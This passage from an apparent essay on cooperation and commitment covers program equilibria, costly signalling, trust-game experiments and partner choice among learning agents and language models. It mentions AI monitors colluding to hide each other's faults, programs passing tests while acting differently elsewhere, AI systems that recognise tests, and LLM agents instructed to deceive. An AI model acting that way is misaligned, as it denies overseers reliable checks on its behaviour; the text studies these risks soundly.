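| Go ahead anyway | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Call the project off | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict the refuser's share | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If all five commit, each earns 2, so either sanction gives the refuser a reason to join. But some people may refuse regardless, and calling the project off becomes more wasteful as groups grow. If one person in ten always refuses, five people will all agree 59 per cent of the time, and twenty people only 12 per cent. Restriction lets the others continue if they can keep the refuser out without too much effort or expense. This is possible with a shared workshop, which they can lock, but not with cleaner air, which everyone breathes.

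People can also abuse the power to restrict access. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) warn in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that people can use cooperative skills to exclude others. A group might shut out someone who rejected terms because they were unfair.

Han describes another approach, in which penalties apply only to those who voluntarily commit. In a model of competing AI developers, each chooses whether to follow safety precautions or move faster without them. Under some conditions, everyone would be better off if developers were careful, but competition favours recklessness. Penalising all unsafe development reduces it, but also suppresses innovation when the benefits outweigh the risks. Penalising unsafe development only by those who had promised to be careful avoids this side effect and still greatly reduces unsafe behaviour where it is harmful.

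### Programs that read each other

Agreements need someone to enforce them after a breach. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for computer programs to do without an enforcer. Each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

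Suppose Rose and Bill use such programs to decide whether to exchange caps, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before. Both submit this program:

```
If the other program's text is identical to this text, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

The programs match, so Rose and Bill swap caps and get 2 each. If Rose submitted any other program, Bill's program would detect the difference and keep his cap. She could then get at most 1, so changing her program would lose her at least 1. The same is true for Bill. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

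In the ordinary game, Rose can keep her cap without affecting Bill's choice. Here she can keep it only by submitting a different program, which changes what his program does.

But CliqueBot is brittle. If Rose adds a comment or renames a variable, her program behaves the same way, but the texts no longer match, so both players end with 1. Two programmers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write different texts. CliqueBot would even defect against a program that always cooperates. It therefore works best for people who have already agreed on a text, and reaching that agreement is part of the problem they needed help with.

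### Cooperation by proof

One repair is to look for a proof of how the other program will behave. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Because the proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against DupocBot while DupocBot cooperates.

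It is less obvious what happens when DupocBot meets its own copy. Each seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on without end. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this:

1. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.
2. DupocBot's code implies that if there is a short enough proof of P, then DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
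3. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. If the maximum length is large enough, both copies find it and cooperate.

The third step applies to ordinary proofs of any length. Critch developed a version for searches with a limit, which real programs need.

The same argument implies that two copies of CupodBot, a more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, defect against each other. If there is a proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, CupodBot finds it and defects, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Two copies of the suspicious DupocBot, however, cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open question by showing that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

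Even when a program is simple and its code is readable, other agents may be unable to prove that its behaviour is limited. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects against CupodBot and cooperates with everything else. It always cooperates with DupocBot, but only after its own search for a proof has failed. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a short proof of that failure, and whether one exists depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If there is none, DupocBot defects even though the program cooperates.

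Long proof searches are also impractical to run, so instead of running the programs, Duclaux and colleagues worked out mathematically what they would do. Attempts to analyse arbitrary code have gone badly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three did not use it and played at random.

### Cooperation by simulation

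A program can also run its partner's program to see what it does. But if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without checking. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies meet. Each simulation starts another until one cooperates without checking, which takes 20 runs on average. Each earlier simulation then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. Unlike CliqueBot, Oesterheld's program responds only to behaviour, so comments and variable names make no difference.

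It slightly rewards a program that always defects. With the payoffs from the cap exchange, such a program would earn a payoff of 3 in 5 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, compared with 2 if it cooperated. A partner that cooperates with probability q earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q. If ε is below one half, this rises with q, so the partner does best by always cooperating. A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the simulations longer.

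In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain that a more general form of this program in effect simulates a repeated game, but it works poorly with more than two players. With three, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. If ε is 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number can grow without end.

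### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If Bill submits a program that always defects, Rose can do no better than defect too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

Unequal outcomes can also be stable. Cooper and colleagues cite Tennenholtz's proof that program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the other player could limit them to. Rose and Bill could both submit a program that, on meeting an exact copy, always hands over Rose's cap but hands over Bill's only 60 per cent of the time. Rose would get 1.2 on average and Bill 2.4. Rose would have no reason to change her program, because Bill's program would then keep his cap, leaving her with at most 1. Players still have to agree on an equilibrium, and the stronger bargainer may get most of the gain.

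Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibria populations reach, using eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found three groups of equilibria. In the first, everyone cooperates and earns 2. In the second, both sides cooperate in 11 of 18 encounters and earn 1.5 on average. In the third, everyone defects and earns nothing. They then simulated populations that started from a random mixture of programs and in which more successful programs became more common. Every population reached full cooperation, and with ten programs 97.5 per cent did. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the programs, and a different selection might include better exploiters.

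### When programs can see only part of each other

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much programs knew about each other, which makes Gauthier's idea of translucency more precise. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that the other was a program it would cooperate with.

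When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signals reflected behaviour, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Cooperation needed a transparency of only 0.14 when programs required 50 per cent confidence, but complete transparency when they required certainty.

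Information about a program helps only if it reveals what the program will do. Suppose Rose can replace a cooperative program with one that defects but looks the same to Bill's program. His program will still cooperate, so she will make the replacement, and he will do the same if he can. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such a replacement, and neither chooses programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. Testing a program from outside has this weakness, because the program may behave well on the tests and differently elsewhere. Whether outsiders can inspect a deployed AI system any better is a separate question.

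Cooperation between programs may be a problem for people who oversee AI systems. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with systems meant to check one another. If two of them cover up each other's faults, they are cooperating against their overseers' interests, and greater transparency between them makes this easier to sustain.

### Threats and disclosure

Readable code can make a threat as credible as a promise. In the ultimatum game, a responder gets 3 of the 4 euros if the proposer knows that she will reject anything less. She can submit a program that rejects lower offers, and a proposer who can simulate it with little computation will find out. If he couldn't examine the program, it would not affect his offer, and the responder would only lose money by rejecting 1 or 2 euros. Easy simulation therefore gives her a reason to make the threat. The proposer might do better if he could show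 that he never examines responders' programs, just as an agent in the envelope game gains by not looking. The responder's threat is an example of what Dafoe and colleagues caution about, that abilities that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce.

Disclosure can also reveal information that a partner can exploit. Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a painting and a buyer would pay 100. If the buyer can read the seller's minimum in her program, he will offer 61 and keep nearly all the gain. A seller who expects this will keep her program secret, even if that makes it harder to trade.

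The seller could instead have the readable part of her program reveal her minimum only to a program that is bound to reveal the buyer's maximum and split the difference. If the buyer submitted such a program, they would trade at 80 and gain 20 each. DiGiovanni and Clifton have analysed games in which players can make commitments and disclose information conditionally. Conditional disclosure fails, however, if players can lie. If the seller could claim that her minimum was 90, the price would be 95, so the buyer's program needs a way to verify her minimum.

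### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models may offer a practical alternative to exact copies, proofs and simulations, because they can judge what code does without proving it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. Some tests removed comments and informative class names, and others replaced every name with a meaningless string.

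| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Changing the names made little difference to the better models, so they were not relying on labels. If half the programs were cooperative and both kinds of mistake were equally common, o4-mini would be right about 88 per cent of the time when it judged a program cooperative. That is more than the three quarters that the trustor needed in the trust game. But the programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a language model. A program that waited until the eleventh round to defect would also count as cooperative.

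Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten games of ten rounds. Between games, each agent could read its partner's previous program and rewrite its own. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but the partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour.

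Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents were moderately exploited. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to predict which kinds of agent would spread in a larger population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could become established. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff always took over.

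These results are weak evidence that visible code itself produced the cooperation. The programs examined their partner's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents soon settled on simple strategies that responded to the partner's previous moves. Such strategies can sustain cooperation in repeated games even when the code is hidden. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier study in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

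In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini repeatedly rewrite a program in response to its partner's code. The model quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games, but its results were unstable in a more complex game where two agents had to collect food together. The players had the same interests in all of these games, so the experiment did not test whether the model would refrain from cheating a partner.

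Glass did away with code and wrote nine strategies in plain language. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Every strategy played as dictator against all nine, including a copy of itself. Five of the results show why conditional sharing did well:

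| Strategy | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with those who would share with this strategy | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Share only with cooperators who do not share with everyone | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

The judgements did not depend much on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The models could also handle differences in wording that would defeat CliqueBot.

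However, the scoring favoured sharing. Each additional unit was worth less to a player who already had many, so receiving a share once made up for giving one about five times. If everyone always took, nobody could gain by switching strategies. When two players each share only if the other would, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with their strategies. The model acting as judge chose sharing, which accounts for some of the cooperation.

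The model also applied every strategy as written, so players could not publish one strategy and follow another. Outside the experiment, a partner would need to know that an agent's published strategy controls what it does.

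## Whether observers can tell a real limit from a pretended one

In Glass's experiment, the model acting as judge could read every player's strategy. People usually have to judge a stranger by indirect signs, such as a promise, a gift or a good record, and a cheat can try to copy any of them. The commitment view depends on some of these signs being reliable, and even people who can leave a cheat do better if they recognise him first.

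### What an honest signal must cost

A costly signal is an act that informs observers because agents who lack the quality it advertises lose more by it or gain less from it. Suppose a trustor and a trustee can play the trust game with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. A trustee who always returns 4 of the 6 euros keeps 2 per round and expects five rounds, so being chosen is worth 10 euros to him. A cheat keeps all 6 euros in the first round and the trustor then drops him, so being chosen is worth 6 euros to him. Before she chooses, the trustor waits to see who will throw a party for the neighbours, even though the party doesn't benefit her.

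If the party costs 7 euros, a faithful trustee can give it and still end with 3. A cheat would lose 1 euro, so he doesn't bother. Any cost between 6 and 10 euros separates them in the same way. Let r be what a faithful agent earns per round, w the chance of another round and t what a cheat gains from a single betrayal. A signal that costs c is honest when

t < c < r/(1 − w)

| Chance of another round | Value of being chosen to a faithful trustee | Value of being chosen to a cheat | Costs that separate them |
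|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | None |
| 0.7 | 6.67 | 6 | 6 to 6.67 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 6 to 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 6 | 6 to 20 |

The signal also fails if a single betrayal is valuable enough. Suppose the trustor gives her chosen trustee a key to her house, so that a cheat could take 12 euros in all. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, the cheat would pay up to 12 euros to be chosen, while a faithful trustee would pay no more than 10. Both would pay for a party costing 7 euros, but only the cheat would pay for one costing 11.

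For the signal to work, a cheat must also have to pay for it again with each new victim. If he could give one party and then cheat a different trustor in each of five rounds, he would collect 30 euros. A lasting badge of honesty is therefore a poor signal unless the next partner hears of a betrayal before meeting the cheat.

This condition is a problem for the commitment view. Whenever some cost separates the two trustees, honouring trust is worth more than a single betrayal, so a trustee with no conscience would also honour it if he expected to stay. The party shows that he expects a long relationship, much as Quillien's gifts showed that the sender already had a reason to stay. When a betrayal is worth 12 euros, only a trustee with a real limit would honour trust, but he cannot prove that he has one by spending money. He needs a sign that is harder for a cheat to produce, such as a calm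 face, since a cheat may blush when he lies.

### Gifts from people who care about the receiver

Senders may also differ in how much they care about the person they want to impress. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) models a sender who can help a receiver before she decides whether to trust him. The sender has a stake V in her welfare, meaning that each unit she gains is worth V units to him. V is negative if he benefits from her losses.

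Suppose both get 0 if she does not trust him, and both get 1 if she trusts him and he honours that trust. If he betrays her, he gets 1.5 and she loses 1. If she trusts him, he compares 1 + V with 1.5 − V, so he honours her trust if V is more than a quarter. The table shows the most that different senders would spend on a gift that earns her trust.

| Sender's stake in the receiver | Would he repay her trust? | Most he would pay for a gift that is useless to her | Most he would pay for a gift worth 2 to her |
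|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (enemy) | No | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 (indifferent) | No | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | No | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 (close friend) | Yes | 1.8 | 3.4 |

If the sender must be either a close friend or indifferent, a useless gift that costs 1.6 shows that he is a close friend. But an enemy would pay more for such a gift than any friend would, because he looks forward to the recipient's loss as well as his own gain. A useful gift works better, since friends like to see her benefit and enemies do not. If it costs slightly more than 1.75, almost everyone who would repay her will give it, and nobody who would betray her will.

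The condition behind the table is

V_t(b + R − P) + (R − P) > c > V_u(b + S − P) + (T − P)

where V_t is the stake of a trustworthy sender, V_u that of an untrustworthy one, and b the gift's benefit to the receiver. R, P, T and S are the payoffs for repaid trust, no trust, betraying and being betrayed. As T rises, the gift has to cost more to deter cheats. At T = 2, an indifferent sender would pay as much for a useless gift as the most devoted friend. At T = 3, nobody would repay the receiver's trust, so there is nothing left to signal.

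Barclay and colleagues also find that receivers don't need signals from people they care about enough. With the payoffs in the table, a receiver whose stake in the sender is more than two thirds would trust him blindly, because his gain from betraying her would make up for her loss. Signals matter most between people who have some stake in each other, but less than that.

The main example is the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert. Martu women who hunt small animals share the meat so widely that good hunters often take home little of their own catch. Those who give away a larger proportion, not just a larger amount, gain a reputation for generosity and better access to hunting partners. This fits the model, because a large gift from a hunter with plenty to spare is weaker evidence of how much she values the recipients. Generous hunters may gain in other ways too, so the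 example does not show that signalling is the reason they share.

### False advertising

Fraser (2013), in *False Advertising in Biological Markets*, argues that cheats remain a problem for partner choice, although its supporters sometimes claim that it avoids them. Cheats who cannot profit from an existing partnership may still profit from misrepresenting themselves to get into one. Fraser accepts that competition to be chosen helps explain cooperation, but argues that people often need reliable information before they form a partnership, and that research on partner choice has paid too little attention to what makes this information reliable.

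Suppose one trustee promises to return 4 euros and will do so, while another promises 5 and will return nothing. A trustor who believes both picks the cheat. Competition among more candidates makes this mistake more likely, because honest trustees can only promise what they are willing to return, whereas a cheat can promise all 6 euros.

A signal can be honest without being costly to honest people. In *Costly signalling theories*, Fraser (2012) explains that signals can be reliable if deception is possible but unprofitable. He criticises Maynard Smith and Harper, and Searcy and Nowicki, whose influential reviews do not count a signal as costly signalling if it stays honest because others punish liars. The reviewers object that costly signalling requires honest signals to be costly, and that punishment needs an explanation. Fraser thinks neither is a good reason to exclude these cases.

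Suppose a trustee leaves a deposit of 13 euros with a neighbour, who will return it only if he doesn't cheat. An honest trustee loses nothing, while one who cheats to take 12 euros loses 1 euro overall. The deposit works even if the trustor and trustee will never meet again, whereas a party would fail in that case. But the trustor now has to trust the neighbour to hold the money and judge whether the trustee cheated.

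### Judging people by what they say

Stating an intention takes less money or effort than a party or deposit. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) models individuals who can announce that they intend to cooperate before they decide whether to help each other. Some strategies respond to these announcements, which takes mental effort and slightly reduces their payoff. Talk alone could not sustain cooperation when anonymous individuals met at random, but cooperation could emerge in structured populations, where individuals do not all mix freely.

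People nevertheless draw conclusions from talk, including talk about imaginary situations. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked whether people prefer partners who judge by rules to those who judge by consequences. Most of their studies used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. Participants learned that another person had either approved the sacrifice, because five lives matter more than one, or rejected it, because killing is wrong whatever the consequences. They then played a trust game with that person as the trustee. The table shows how much of their money participants sent.

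| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to someone who rejected the killing | Sent to someone who approved it | Preferred the one who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man off a footbridge (hypothetical money) | 219 | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Push a man off a footbridge (real money) | 144 | 59% | 40% | 74% |
| Drop him through a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 65% |
| Divert the trolley towards one worker | 122 | 53% | 59% (difference not significant) | No significant preference |
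| Stab a trapped soldier to spare him torture | 145 | 51% | 64% | 41% |

Participants who would not have pushed the man strongly preferred others who felt the same, while those who would have pushed him generally showed no preference. This suggests that participants were not simply choosing people who agreed with them.

The last two rows suggest that people value something more than rigid rules. When diverting the trolley would kill one worker as a side effect of saving the others, people no longer placed more trust in someone who rejected the sacrifice. In a larger study with 740 participants, 64 per cent of those who read this version preferred a partner who would divert the trolley. In the soldier's case, his comrades could not free him, and he had begged them not to leave him to the enemy. People trusted someone who made an exception for him more than someone who insisted that killing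 is always wrong.

In a follow-up with 454 participants, the soldier clearly asked either to die or to live. Either way, participants sent more money to people who respected his wishes, but did not significantly prefer those people when asked to choose a partner. Everett and colleagues conclude that people trust those who respect others and honour their obligations to them. Respect of this kind is closer to a limit on exploiting a partner than to a rule without exceptions.

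Another of their studies tested whether hesitation reduces trust, as the envelope game would suggest. The 292 participants also learned whether the other person had found the footbridge dilemma very easy or very difficult. People who rejected the sacrifice seemed slightly less trustworthy if they had found the choice difficult, but the difference could be due to chance. People who approved it seemed more moral if they had struggled. Reported difficulty had no clear effect on how much money participants sent, so the study gives little support to the idea that people punish hesitation itself.

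Everett and colleagues measured how much people trusted others, but not whether those others deserved it. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) measured both in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*. They used the trapdoor dilemma to identify people who judged by rules, and economic games to measure how trustworthy and altruistic these people were towards strangers. Others expected them to be more trustworthy and altruistic than people who judged by consequences, but they were not.

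Such a gap can appear without anyone lying. A person's refusal to drop a man through a trapdoor may have little to do with whether they would return a stranger's money. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people who reject such sacrifices react more strongly to causing harm and have fewer antisocial traits. Their judgements might therefore still indicate how likely they are to be violent, but observers seem to infer too much from them.

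Everett and colleagues also suggest that endorsing strict moral rules might be riskier for dishonest people. Someone who claims that lying is always wrong looks like a hypocrite when caught in a lie, whereas someone who thinks it depends on the consequences can make excuses. But this risk exists only if the same observers hear the claim and later discover the lie, which cannot happen in a single anonymous game.

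### Judging people by what they do

Acts that could leave a person worse off seem to be more reliable than statements. Agreeing to help without checking the cost is one such act, because the cost may turn out to be high. In the experiments on uncalculating cooperation by Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, people calculated less when others could observe how they made their decisions, and those who cooperated without calculating turned out to be more trustworthy than those who calculated first.

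Punishing someone for cheating others is another sacrifice that might show good character. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, also published in 2016 by a group led by Jordan, argues that people who do this are trusted more. Everett and colleagues cite Jordan's research as evidence that such people are also more trustworthy. But a punisher may simply enjoy hurting people, so punishment is harder to interpret than help.

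*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports an online experiment with 2,253 participants. A "dictator" divided 50 cents with another person, either evenly or by keeping 45 cents. An onlooker, one of 902, had a separate 50 cents and could respond if the division was unfair. Some onlookers could pay to reduce the dictator's money, and others could pay to increase the victim's. Each cent they spent changed the other person's money by one cent. An onlooker later became the trustee in a trust game, in which a new participant could send them up to 30 cents, which the experimenters tripled.

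| | Onlookers who could punish | Onlookers who could help |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending | 9 cents | 16 cents |
| Share who spent nothing | 58% | 29% |
| How often trustors chose the one who spent more | 36 of 56 times | 63 of 65 times |

Onlookers spent about 5 cents more when the trustor would learn what they had done. They spent about another 3 cents when the trustor could choose between two of them, but this further increase was not significant.

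The acts were still informative, because onlookers who spent more on punishing or helping returned a larger share of the money in the trust game. Trustors sent more money to these onlookers. Trustors were also right to pay more attention to helping, because someone who spent nothing on helping was less trustworthy than someone who spent nothing on punishing. The findings should be read with caution because about half of the trustors failed at least one question about the rules, although excluding them did not weaken the link between spending and trust. The researchers had also not registered their predictions in advance.

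The cost probably did not keep these signals honest. Trustors sent 18 cents on average, which became 54, so a selfish onlooker could have spent a little more than the average of 16 cents on helping, won the trustor's favour and kept the rest. Evidently, too few did so to make the signal unreliable. It may have worked because people who are generous in one task tend to be generous in the next, a pattern that Kovacs and colleagues also found. The signal might become less reliable if participants had time to learn how profitable faking it was.

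### Signals chosen in haste

If people signal commitment by instinct, they should do it more honestly when they have no time to calculate. *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment* (Lang, Ružičková and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with 2,223 participants. They played a public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a common pool, and could send signals of commitment that varied in cost. Some had to decide quickly whether to send a signal, while others had to wait before deciding.

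Under time pressure, only high-cost signals separated cooperators from selfish players, and people who sent them did not consistently contribute more afterwards. When people had time to think, cooperators chose the low-cost signal more often than selfish players did, and they contributed more to the pool. The LEVYNA research team concludes from its studies that a signal's reliability depends both on its cost and on how intuition and deliberation interact.

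It makes sense for an honest person to prefer cheaper signals. In the trust game with a party, a faithful trustee ends with 3.50 euros if the party costs 6.50 and 50 cents if it costs 9.50. Once a signal is expensive enough to deter cheats, spending more is wasteful. It is harder to explain why selfish players did not copy the cheap signal once they had time to think.

LEVYNA reports a possible answer from three other studies with 1,341 participants, some of them Christians who copied out religious texts as a signal. The researchers propose that committed and uncommitted people estimate the drawbacks and benefits of the same signal differently. Committed believers may associate it with social benefits that others do not value. If so, a signal that takes little effort can be honest even when it takes everyone the same effort. This holds only while outsiders have no other use for the trust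 it earns, because a swindler who wanted the congregation's savings would also have a reason to copy the texts.

These results are compatible with the finding that calculating makes people seem less trustworthy. Lang's cooperators had time to work out how to show that they would cooperate, whereas the agent in the envelope game loses trust by working out whether to cheat. An observer who sees only a pause may not know which of the two the person was doing.

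### How much of the past observers need to see

Past conduct is often better evidence than a signal, because a cheat can build a good record only by behaving well. But partners rarely see all of it. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies people who meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma and see only a few of each other's past actions. A few members of the population always follow the same strategy. In the arrangement that sustains cooperation, people cooperate with a partner who has no visible defections and defect against one who has two or more. If they see only one defection, some defect and others cooperate.

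An example shows why the reaction to a single defection must not be too strong. Suppose two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 2. Everyone sees two of their partner's last 20 actions, so on average two later partners will see each defection. Let q be the share of people who defect after seeing one. Each partner who does so changes the original defector's payoff from 2 to −2, a drop of 4, so a defection reduces the defector's later earnings by 2 × 4 × q = 8q on average.

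A defection loses a person 8q later, where q is the share of people who react to a single defection. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1, so people cooperate with each other if 8q is more than 1. Defecting against a known cheat saves 2, so people protect themselves against cheats only if 8q is less than 2. Both conditions hold if q is between one eighth and one quarter. If everyone reacted, defecting against a cheat would save 2 now and lose 8 later, so people would cooperate even with cheats to keep their own records clean.

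Seeing more actions does not remove this problem. If everyone saw ten of the last 20 actions, a defection would reduce later earnings by 40q, and no more than one person in 20 could react to a single defection. Cooperation also becomes impossible to sustain in this way if people gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against another defector. If a cooperator who meets a defector loses only 0.5, for example, the later loss would have to be more than 1 to protect cooperators but less than 0.5 to let people defend themselves. As with indirect reciprocity, people could avoid the difficulty if they also saw what earlier partners had done, or if they could refuse to deal with defectors.

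Observers may need only a few rounds to expose someone who cheats often, but they need far more to detect someone who waits for a large temptation. Suppose half of all trustees have a real limit and the rest cheat only when an unusually large sum is at stake, which happens in one round in five. After five clean rounds, a trustor who cannot tell which rounds involved a large sum can be 75 per cent sure that a trustee has a real limit. She needs about that much confidence before sending her 3 euros when such a sum is at stake. If a large sum is at stake in only one round in 100, she needs about 110 clean rounds to be equally sure.

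If an observer knows that a trustee's limit has never been tested, no number of rounds of good behaviour will help her tell whether it is real. The same is true if the trustee behaves well only while someone is watching, a problem that also arises with AI systems that recognise tests.

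## Whether artificial agents reward partners that limit themselves

So far the evidence on partner choice has come mostly from people and from simple simulated strategies. Agents that learn from experience might behave differently, because they need not start with any sense of fairness or dislike of cheats. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested whether such agents would learn to cooperate if they could choose whom to play with. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually repeats those that earn more reward. Each agent's only reward was its own payoff in the game.

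### Learners that choose whom to play

In each round, every agent picked another agent, and the two played one prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperated, each got 3, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 0. Agents saw only each other's most recent action. Any number of agents could pick the same partner, and a chosen agent could not refuse.

With so little information, an agent could learn only four strategies. It could always cooperate, always defect, copy what its partner had last done (tit-for-tat), or do the opposite. Over 14 runs, the populations typically went through four stages:

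1. Agents picked partners almost at random and learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 episodes of training, they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, and they cheated them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, they learned to defect against partners who had just defected, so cheating became less profitable.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy.

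The payoffs explain why retaliation spread. Ten defectors might pick an agent that had just cooperated. That agent would earn nothing by cooperating with them and 10 by defecting against them all. Once agents retaliated, a defector gained 1 immediately but lost at least 2 in the next game against a tit-for-tat partner, who would have cooperated if the defector's last action had been cooperative.

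Agents paired at random soon learned to defect and never stopped. Defecting always earns 1 more in a single game, so cooperation is worth learning only if a good record is rewarded later. It isn't rewarded when everyone defects whatever their partner has done. Partner choice gave cooperators more games and so more chances to meet someone who cooperated, even if only by accident. The agents chose a random move 5 per cent of the time. When this rate was too low, they never reached cooperation, even with twice as much training. When it was higher, they went through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end.

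Agents that always cooperated had something close to a behavioural limit, but how much they gained from being chosen depended on how other agents behaved. In the second stage, other agents chose them most often by far, but they earned about the same as everyone else because most of the agents choosing them were defectors. They did much better in the third stage, when others had learned to retaliate against defectors. They even earned more than the retaliators, who damaged their own records each time they punished a defector.

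The limit itself was invisible, however. A defector could not tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat agent that had just cooperated, and this protected the unconditional cooperators. If a known defector could have identified them, it would have earned 4 from each, compared with 1 from a retaliator. In a game where both sides move at once, an agent that advertises unconditional cooperation needs to be able to refuse partners, or it will attract defectors.

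These agents chose a new partner every round, so unlike the evolving programs of Graser and colleagues, they never had to decide whether to leave a continuing relationship. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten learning agents developed their own way of scoring each other while playing a donation game, in which one agent can give something up to help another. They learned to cooperate with any agent whose score was above −0.3 and to defect against any agent whose score was below −0.6.

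But the score did not measure good conduct, and a newcomer to this population would have been wrong to take a high score as a sign of honesty. Cooperation lowered the opponent's score by about 1 and defection raised it by about 1, so the agents settled into a pattern of alternation that none could profitably break.

### What language models could see and choose

Language models do not learn these games from scratch, because their training data includes a great deal about them. Early results depended heavily on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the highest-earning half of each generation survived and passed on advice about the donation game. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. The experiment selected agents by their earnings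 rather than by whether others wanted them as partners.

Four experiments published in 2026 add to this evidence. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation advantageous. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) let agents gossip about each other. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) showed agents a stranger's reputation score. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) contrasted an individual's record with the behaviour of their group.

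| Study | Models | Game | What agents saw | Choice of partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Four social dilemmas | In the reputation tests, the partner's last three rounds | None: random partners every round |
| Zhu and colleagues | Eight, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mainly the donation game | Public messages from earlier recipients | None: random pairs that never met again |
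| Jung and colleagues | Five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters | Prisoner's dilemma | In the reputation test, a score and a short history | None: assigned strangers |
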